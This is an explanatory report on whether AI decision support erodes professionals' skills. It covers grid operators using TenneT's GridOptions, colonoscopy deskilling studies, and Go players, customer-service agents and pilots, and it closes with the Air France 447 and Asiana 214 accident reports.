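Seeing several plans might help operators reject a bad one. For example, an operator may ask why one plan lowers the loading far more than similar plans do. But all the plans depend on the same forecast, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in it. If the forecast omits 70 megawatts from one facility, every plan in the table may look safer than it is, and the plan with the lowest forecast loading could be the most dangerous.

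A test would show operators the same flawed plan either as the only recommendation or as one of several options. Some flaws should be ones operators can see by comparing plans, and others should come from the forecast. Showing several options would probably help operators more with the flaws they can see by comparison.

With eight users, TenneT could detect only a large effect. Suppose each operator judges five flawed plans with each display, which gives 40 judgements per display. If the operators catch 60% of the flaws, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points if the judgements were independent, and it is somewhat larger because the same people judge several plans. Several grid companies would have to run the test together to detect a modest improvement.

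### Four kinds of support

GridOptions has become a test case for AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's researchers want AI to do more than recommend. Bainbridge objected to having people supervise a machine that outperforms them, and *The supportive AI framework* (Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger, 2025) extends that objection to AI whose recommendations people must accept or reject. The framework is instead meant to support people's own decision-making, learning, trust and motivation.

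The framework has four modes of support. The examples below adapt suggestions by Hamouche and colleagues to the case of a power line that will overload tomorrow.

| Mode | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives information or explanations | A map shows how solar parks in one area load the line |
| Exploration | Lets the operator test ideas | The operator opens a coupler in a simulation and sees the new loadings |
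| Animation | Prompts the operator to think | The AI asks which signs led the operator to expect the overload to fade by evening |
| Mirroring | Shows operators patterns in their own decisions | A chart shows that the operator tends to underestimate loadings on windy days |

GridOptions mainly offers transparency, with limited exploration of ready-made plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding animation, such as an alert when the tool recommends an action for the first time, or a question about whether a plan fits what the operator knows. The alert would draw attention to unfamiliar plans, but it wouldn't help when a familiar plan no longer works.

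Hamouche and colleagues combine the modes with Kolb's learning cycle. For each of the cycle's four phases, they list functions that help an operator perceive a situation, understand it, foresee what comes next and decide what to do. After a congested day, for instance, the AI could replay events and highlight the cues the operator missed, or compare the outcome with what the operator had predicted.

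Some of these functions leave more of the thinking to the operator than others. In one, the AI encourages operators to form their own if-then rules from patterns they have seen. In another, it drafts the rules for them from past successes. If people learn by drawing conclusions from their own experience, the first should teach them more, although the second may produce better rules. An experiment could give operators one function or the other and later test them on unfamiliar grid conditions.

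A different drawback of mirroring is that the AI has to record where operators look and which information they ignore so that it can show them afterwards. Operators might value this as private feedback but resent it if managers could see it, and feeling watched could reduce the autonomy that supports motivation. A trial would need to measure how operators feel about being recorded as well as what they learn from the feedback.

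The right mode may also depend on experience. For *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler held five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario. They concluded that novices need guidance and examples from past cases, whereas experts benefit more from counterarguments and alternative interpretations than from advice. Five interviews can't show that such a design works, but the conclusion fits the theory that worked examples help beginners most.

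### Letting operators enter their own remedies

Leyli-abadi and colleagues' most concrete proposal for GridOptions is to let operators enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the recommended ones. They expect this to help operators learn by exploring their assumptions and seeing cause and effect. For example, an operator who thinks opening coupler A will relieve an overloaded line could see whether it does and where the power goes instead.

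They also expect it to support motivation. Mussi and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say that people's motivation to work with AI depends on meaningful tasks, autonomy and timely feedback. Entering a plan gives the operator a more meaningful role and a choice of what to try, and a quick simulation provides the feedback.

Koster's observations suggest that operators would use such a function. They constantly formed ideas about the state of the grid and checked them in the simulator. But they could do this only for present conditions, because their forecasting tools gave them no practical way to test and refine plans for later. Koster also reports that operators got pride and satisfaction from solving congestion, but not from their limited influence over what was coming. Koster watched eight operators and talked with four, so these impressions are a reason to try the design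 but don't show that it would work.

The experiments with radiologists and meal choices suggest that placing two plans side by side may achieve little by itself, so simulating the operator's own plan is probably the more useful part of the proposal. TenneT could test this by having some operators simulate their plans without seeing the AI's, while others simulate theirs and see the AI's too.

### Planning together at three time horizons

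How much an operator can contribute depends on the time available. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators thinking aloud in two control-room sessions. They then designed a different way of working with the AI for each of three time horizons:

- Real time: Part of the grid has failed and another failure could be serious. The operator restricts the AI's search to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan from the results.
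- Later the same day: The operator notices that most of the good plans change the same substation. They fix that change and ask the AI what to add if the overload gets worse. This produces a staggered plan, with further actions in reserve.
- The day before: Weather forecasts disagree about where the overload will occur. The operator selects two of them, and the AI finds plans for each and tests every plan against the other forecast. The operator can then wait to see which forecast is closer before acting.

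The day-before design addresses a weakness of the current tool. A plan that works only if one forecast is correct would fail when tested against the other, so the operator would find out how fragile it is. But the test wouldn't reveal an error that both forecasts share, such as a facility's false declaration.

In all three designs, operators steer the search more than they devise plans themselves. When planning for later the same day, they start from the AI's proposals, see which substation keeps appearing and build a plan around it. They practise setting priorities and spotting what a plan lacks, but get less practice in finding a remedy from scratch. The AI's first proposals may also influence which remedies they consider, as an early route suggestion did for the pilots.

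Koster's thesis turned these ideas into a mock-up of a new interface. Operators could choose which substations the AI should consider, start from a plan they already trusted, and set a limit on the calculation time. They could also save several plans and watch how well each held up as new forecasts arrived. This feature could teach them which kinds of plan are robust, because they would also see the results of plans they had not used.

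Two TenneT experts reviewed the mock-up, but no operators tried it. Both experts liked being able to follow plans over time. The lead engineer of the optimisation tool was less convinced that operators should guide the search, and thought the software should ideally do a perfect job on its own once properly constrained.

This disagreement is about why operators should be involved. If they guide the search because they have information the software lacks, such as which crew is available tonight, their guidance becomes less useful as the software gains access to that information. If they guide it to keep their skills for days when the software or its forecasts fail, they would need the practice even with a perfect optimiser. They could get that practice in a simulator instead of during a live shift, and TenneT would have to weigh the extra training against slower planning.

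### Judging the job before designing the screen

A better interface may not help operators if their remaining job is impossible or they learn nothing from it. Zinsli and colleagues therefore propose assessing the job first. The design team uses observations and interviews to find out how people actually do the work, which may differ from the written procedure. It then lists what AI could do, separating functions that support a person from those that replace one, and describes what would remain for people to do. The team revises this division of work until the human role is acceptable, and only then designs the interface.

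One criterion is whether people keep using the knowledge they need. The rating is low if they rarely apply it, medium if they apply it occasionally and high if they apply it continuously. Another is how much of the learning cycle people complete. A rough application to GridOptions might look like this:

| Part of the work | Who does it | Use of knowledge | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out which lines will overload | Operator, using the tool's tables | High | Medium |
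| Thinking of possible remedies | Software | Low | Low |
| Weighing the plans and choosing one | Operator | High | Medium |

The ratings for learning are only medium because operators can't easily try out their own ideas in the tool. Letting them enter and simulate remedies would raise both ratings in the middle row. It might also improve their learning in the last row, since they would see how their preferred plan compares with the others.

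The same method can lead to using less AI. In Zinsli and colleagues' revised design for their fictional heating company, staff analyse building data without AI and propose systems themselves, and the AI lists evidence for and against each proposal. The researchers consider this unproblematic for knowledge and learning, partly because people propose the ideas. GridOptions also presents the advantages and disadvantages of each option, but the software proposes the options, so the researchers' favourable assessment doesn't necessarily apply to it.

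The ratings are judgements, and nobody has yet shown that they predict what people learn. A grid company could test this by rating several control-room jobs, measuring how well the operators plan unaided today and again in two years, and comparing the changes with the ratings.

### Trials in power, rail and air traffic

AI4REALNET has published more designs than results from trials with operators. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the EU's research website CORDIS, says the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025. The project had also prepared simulators for power grids, railways and air traffic, and procedures for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience. The report gives no results from trials with operators in any of these fields. In 2026, Hamouche and colleagues still described evaluation studies of the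 learning functions as a goal.

The three fields would test different parts of the framework. For railways, Mussi and colleagues describe a system in which the AI can check the dispatcher's rescheduling ideas as well as propose its own. In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors, the regions of airspace that controllers manage. They currently do this without an integrated support tool, so researchers could measure their unaided decisions before AI is introduced. This would now be harder at TenneT, where senior operators have used GridOptions for some time.

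Railways are introducing simpler forms of advice. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* describes an assistant called ADA-PMB, whose recommendations dispatchers accept or reject. DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's railway network, planned to build it into the dispatchers' normal screens by December 2026 and extend it to more of the country from 2027.

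Wäfler and colleagues think this kind of system overstrains people, so the expansion could be a useful test of their argument. If some regions get the assistant later than others, DB InfraGO could give dispatchers in the early and late regions the same simulated disruptions, without AI, before and after the early regions adopt it. It could also let dispatchers in a few regions enter their own solutions before seeing the assistant's.

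### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

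Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Article 14 does not specify how many wrong recommendations an operator should be able to catch, or require companies to test operators' unaided skill. A grid company could follow its wording by teaching operators about automation bias and giving them a button to reject plans, without checking whether they reject bad ones.

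It is also uncertain whether Article 14 covers GridOptions. The Act lists AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing the electricity supply. GridOptions suggests plans the evening before and leaves every decision to the operator, so it may not count as one. Its first version uses conventional optimisation, so lawyers could also dispute whether that version meets the Act's definition of AI. Railway and aviation products mostly fall under their own safety laws, which are supposed to adopt the Act's requirements over time.

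Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Unless the postponement became law in time, the requirements have applied for four months. Even if they are in force, the Act generally exempts systems that were in use before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly. If GridOptions counts as high-risk AI, redesigning it to let operators enter their own plans could therefore subject it to requirements that don't apply to the present version.

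## Skills measured before and after AI arrives at work

TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions did not measure how well operators plan without it. Endoscopy clinics can check unaided skill more easily, because they routinely record what each doctor finds. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

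### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after AI was introduced. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

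| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If detection had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 9 of 1,000 comparisons. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

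Other measures did not change significantly. Doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.43 afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. Patients with at least one adenoma had almost the same average number (1.91 and 1.92). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, also barely changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. They may have overlooked only the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

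The fall also varied greatly between clinics.

| Clinic | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. However, an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck and tends to drop back by itself. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's smaller change could be due to chance. A few doctors therefore account for much of the overall fall. The statistical model gave each doctor a different starting level but seems to have applied the same AI effect to everyone. If the effect varied between doctors, the true uncertainty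 is larger than the published interval.

### Patients, workload and effort

Lack of practice can't easily explain the fall, because these doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead.

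The researchers similarly suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. This could become a habit that persists when they work without AI.

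A randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the Polish doctors had kept their skill and merely made less effort on days without AI, their detection rate on days with AI should have been about 34% (28.4% × 1.2). It was 25.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so something seems to have lowered detection on days with AI as well as days without it.

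The doctors may have searched less carefully every day, with or without AI, and the AI may have made up for only part of it. Or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. If that alone had lowered the unaided rate to 22.4%, a 20% gain from AI would give 27%, close to what the clinics recorded. The rate on AI days therefore suggests that reduced effort on days without AI isn't the whole explanation, but it can't show whether the doctors or the patients changed.

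The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 for the earlier ones, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of older patients would lower detection by only about 1 point (0.05 × 21). The larger share of men should have raised detection slightly. The recorded differences between the groups therefore explain little of the fall in detection.

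Unrecorded differences between patients might explain more of the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, who may have had less urgent symptoms or a lower risk of adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly. When they grouped patients by reason, detection fell in all five groups, including the one with unknown reasons, but each group was too small to give a clear result alone.

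The suspension also makes it less clear how much the doctors' workload rose. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Osmani suggested that a busier schedule could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the doctors had previously spent part of their week on screening, their total workload may have risen much less than that count did. The researchers didn't have records of how long the doctors spent examining each patient, so they couldn't use them to test the fatigue and effort explanations.

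Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who can leave spotting growths to AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Such a shift is harmless as long as the clinic preserves the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish data show no sign of a compensating improvement, since the doctors did not find more advanced adenomas, but the study measured few of the things that might have improved.

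The letter also recommends regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors already did roughly half their procedures without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. So either such practice isn't enough by itself to keep people attentive, or the fall had a different cause. A clinic that adopts this practice should check whether it works.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They kept the study periods short to limit other changes over time, but accept that only trials with careful control conditions can show whether the effect is real. They are more cautious than the headline of Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, which describes the early results as "not good".

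### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Half the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in unaided examinations, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

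*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because the hospital had no group of doctors who never used AI. Skilled doctors might also have improved over the three years without AI, perhaps by more. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also attributes the decline in the Polish study mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

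The Japanese patients may not have been as well matched as they seemed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that AI may draw attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. The researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 21 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. This defence of the AI is reasonable, but if matching failed to balance the patients on cancer, they may also have differed in ways that affect the study's other results.

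Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a direct test. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, and expected the doctors to learn something lasting from AI.

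| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their final results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as their first. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Three of the six found more after they stopped using the AI than before they started, and three found less.

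Norway's result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the before-and-after comparison runs from a small improvement to a fall of about 5 points, from 28% to 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months between their first and last phases, and trainees would normally improve in that time, so if their skill stayed level, AI might have held them back. Some of them also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

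The two studies could also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may end once the AI is gone. A loss that disappears this easily would look more like a change in attention than a lost skill. The Norwegian measure also left out growths under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook, so a doctor who searched less carefully could miss more of them without changing the figures.

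Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Using AI may make experienced endoscopists look less carefully when it is off, but nobody has shown that they lose the ability to find adenomas.

### Better results with AI do not measure skill without it

In the Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, AI-supported reading found 67 more of every 1,000 cancers than standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

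These results matter to a woman deciding where to go for screening. But the researchers randomised women rather than radiologists, and did not test how well each radiologist read without AI before and after using it. Radiologists' performance with AI could rise whether their unaided skill fell, stayed the same or improved.

A trial of this kind could make a loss of skill look like a benefit of AI. In the Polish clinics, detection after AI arrived was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so someone who saw only those months would conclude that AI raised detection by about 3 percentage points. But detection was 28.4% before AI arrived, about 3 points higher than with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that many colonoscopy trials have overstated AI's benefits in this way, because doctors who use AI for some patients may do worse on patients in the comparison group. The same could happen in mammography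 if radiologists who work with AI also read for the comparison group.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for military veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after AI arrived at 42 randomly selected facilities, and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without the devices. The gain relative to the facilities without AI was therefore 4.9 percentage points (4.2 + 0.7). Deskilling from AI use can't have inflated this gain by lowering the comparison doctors' performance, because they didn't have the devices. The report doesn't give separate figures for unaided work at the facilities with AI, so it can't show whether doctors there still detected adenomas as often without it.

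### Customer-service agents and Go players who improved

Unexpected AI outages can show how well users work without it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The gain was larger among those who had used it for longer or followed its suggestions more closely.

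Nobody chose these outages to suit particular agents or customers, so they are a better test than comparing people who like AI with people who don't. The agents seem to have learned useful explanations and phrases from the AI's suggestions. But outages are short, and chat length measures only one part of the job. The agents may have remembered answers to common problems without getting better at diagnosing new ones.

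The assistant's benefits also depended on agents' skill. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review that summarises an early version of the study, reports large gains for newer and less-skilled agents and no significant gains for the best. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment on the shopping platform Alibaba, found that customers' ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. Customers were rating work done with AI available, so the fall does not show that the best agents lost skill. The researchers leave long-run learning and deskilling to future work.

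Professional Go players have improved too. AI overtook the best humans at this board game in 2016, but players compete without AI, so tournament games test their unaided skill. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. Decisions improved markedly once such programs existed, and players tried more new moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI in elite games, describes a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues, which found that move quality was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving most.

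Other changes in professional Go could have had the same effect, but a natural experiment makes that explanation less likely. The review describes another study by Shin and colleagues of players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also have limited the soldiers' practice in other ways, so the lack of access may not explain the whole difference.

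Since a program also judged the moves, players could have raised their scores by copying it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues attribute the improvement to more than blind copying and argue that the programs helped people reason better. Copying the first moves of a game is fairly easy, but an opponent soon creates a position that nobody has memorised. Go may also be unusual, since *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case of machines' discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

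### Accountants and pilots who had stopped doing part of the job

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm where software had taken over the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff found that they no longer knew how to do the work properly. The researchers trace this to a gradual process in which employees trusted the software, paid less attention to what it was doing and checked its results less, and so became more dependent on it. Neither they nor their managers noticed, because the accounts kept coming out right.

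This is the clearest description of deskilling at work, but it relies on interviews held afterwards. The firm had not tested its accountants beforehand, so it is impossible to tell how much skill each had lost, or how many had never learned the task. The software also followed fixed rules, unlike today's AI, and did the work instead of giving advice. The case is a stronger warning for a grid company that lets software carry out its switching plans than for one whose operators compare several plans every evening.

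*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many reported that they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation did better at these tasks.

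The experiment had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. Simulator studies do have one advantage over air accidents as evidence, which is that researchers also see the pilots who cope. The result also qualifies a remark in Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori's reply, which cites research showing that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, because manual and thinking skills can last for different lengths of time. Planning a switching sequence is more like navigating than like holding an aircraft steady, so a grid operator probably has more reason to worry about losing skills than a pilot who hasn't hand-flown for a month.

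### Practice, feedback and time to study the AI

These cases differ in whether people kept doing the task, how they learned of their mistakes and how long they could study what the AI produced.

| Group | Still did the task themselves? | Feedback on their own work | Time to study the machine's output | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | Yes, on about half their procedures | Little, since a missed adenoma stays hidden | Seconds | Lower detection, cause disputed |
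| Customer-service agents | Yes, they sent every reply | The customer's next message | Seconds to minutes | Faster chats than before AI |
| Go players | Yes, in every tournament game | The result, and a program's analysis | Hours | Better moves |
| Accountants | No | Almost none | Ample, but little reason to use it | Could no longer do the work properly |
| Airline pilots | Rarely, for hand-flying and unaided navigation | Periodic simulator checks | Long periods in cruise | Hand skills mostly intact, thinking skills weaker |

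Continued practice seems to matter most in the two extreme cases. The accountants stopped doing the work and lost the skill, while the Go players kept playing and got better. Practice alone can't explain the results, though, because the endoscopists had plenty of it. They lacked feedback. A Go player who plays a bad move can find out the same evening and see what the opponent could have done. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma normally never finds out, so a less careful search feels as successful as a thorough one.

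Agents may have learned more than trainee endoscopists because the AI's output took a different form. A box around a growth shows where to look, but not how to search the next stretch of bowel. A suggested reply contains the explanation the customer needs, so an agent who reads it sees something like a worked example. Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on meal choices fit this account, since people learned from an explanation alone but not measurably from one paired with a recommendation. The software engineers who learned a new library also did best without AI at finding errors, the part of the work with the most direct feedback.

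Experience had no consistent effect. Novice agents gained most from the assistant, whereas in Japan only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI. Beginners may gain when AI supplies facts or wording they lack, and experts when they can compare the AI's judgement with their own. But there are few cases and they differ in many ways, so other explanations would fit equally well.

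Like the Go players, a grid operator who uses GridOptions has time to study, in this case the evening before, why one plan lowers a loading more than another, and the simulator gives an immediate answer. But the software generates the plans, so the operator may get no more practice at making them than the accountants got at their own task. If these comparisons hold, the operator should keep the skill of judging plans longer than the skill of making them.

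### What would settle the question

A decisive study would randomly assign the professionals, not only their patients or cases. One group of endoscopists would start using AI and the other would work without it for the same period. If a screening programme closed halfway through, the closure would affect both groups, so the difference between them would still show the effect of AI. Clinics might object to withholding a useful tool, but they could introduce it in stages and randomly choose who gets it first.

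Everyone would take the same test without AI before and after it arrives at work. Detection rates depend on which patients come in, so a better measure is the share of known growths that a doctor finds. A second doctor could examine the same patient right after the first and count the missed growths, or all the doctors could watch recordings in which experts have already identified every growth. Grid operators could plan the same simulated days both times, with the details disguised so they don't remember the answers.

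The researchers would also need to separate lost skill from reduced effort. They could test the AI group once while it still used AI on other days, and again several weeks after removing the AI. If performance recovered as soon as the doctors knew the AI was not coming back, a habit of making less effort would be the likelier explanation. If it stayed low despite their best efforts and returned only with retraining, they would have lost a skill. Examination times and eye movements would help show whether the doctors were searching less, or searching just as hard but seeing less. A further group could have scheduled practice without AI and prompt feedback on what it had missed, to find out which of the two protects performance.

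Such a study would need many more doctors than any so far. For two groups with detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

number per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, that gives about 820 colonoscopies per group. But this assumes that every colonoscopy is independent, and results from the same doctor resemble one another. If each doctor contributes *m* colonoscopies and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the number must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. With 50 colonoscopies per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.02, this factor is 1.98, so each group needs about 1,630 colonoscopies from 33 doctors. The Polish study had 19 doctors in total and the Norwegian study had 13.

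Grid companies have far fewer operators, but can give them all the same dozens of simulated cases, which removes the differences between patients that make clinical data noisy. They would still have to pool operators from several companies and follow them for years. Three months might reveal a change in habits, but the accountants' experience suggests that the more serious loss of skill builds up slowly, while results still look fine.

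## Accident reports, surveys and interviews

A slow loss of skill may go unnoticed until something fails. Accident investigators then work out, sometimes to the second, what the operators saw and did. The two air accidents below show how missing skills and misplaced trust can combine in an emergency, although they involved automation that followed fixed rules rather than AI advice.

### Air France 447

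On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air safety investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft also lost the computer protection that normally prevents a stall. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.)

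| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The less experienced copilot took control and raised the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display was correct again, but the aircraft was still climbing and slowing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began; the pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
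| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned; the aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

The crew never recognised the stall, and the automation's design made it harder to recognise. The screen listed many faults but did not show that conflicting speed readings were behind them. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

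The pilot may have trusted the stall warning too little and the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guides the pilot's steering, too much. He seems to have doubted the stall warning, which was right. Meanwhile, the flight director reappeared and at times pointed nose-up, and the BEA thinks he probably followed it. The flight director was the closest thing to decision support on board. The pilot never said what he was trying to do, so his reasons are uncertain even with a complete cockpit recording.

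It is also doubtful that he had lost a skill, because neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling a loss of speed readings there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they were expecting the warnings.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The runway was clearly visible, but the glideslope, a radio beam that guides the descent, was out of service. A captain new to the 777 was flying, supervised by an instructor on his first flight in that role.

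1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high. The pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally maintains the chosen speed, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
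3. At 500 feet, the speed was exactly right, at 137 knots, but it was falling quickly. The engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing, but continued.
4. At about 200 feet, they realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

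The pilots' association AOPA reported that the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. According to the broadcaster KQED, US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this feature.

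Both descriptions could be right. The pilots had good reason to trust the autothrottle in most modes but not in this one, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity. But the two descriptions call for different remedies, and the NTSB supported both. Boeing should change the design or explain it better if the main problem is a confusing mode, and the airline should change its training if the main problem is a habit of not watching the speed.

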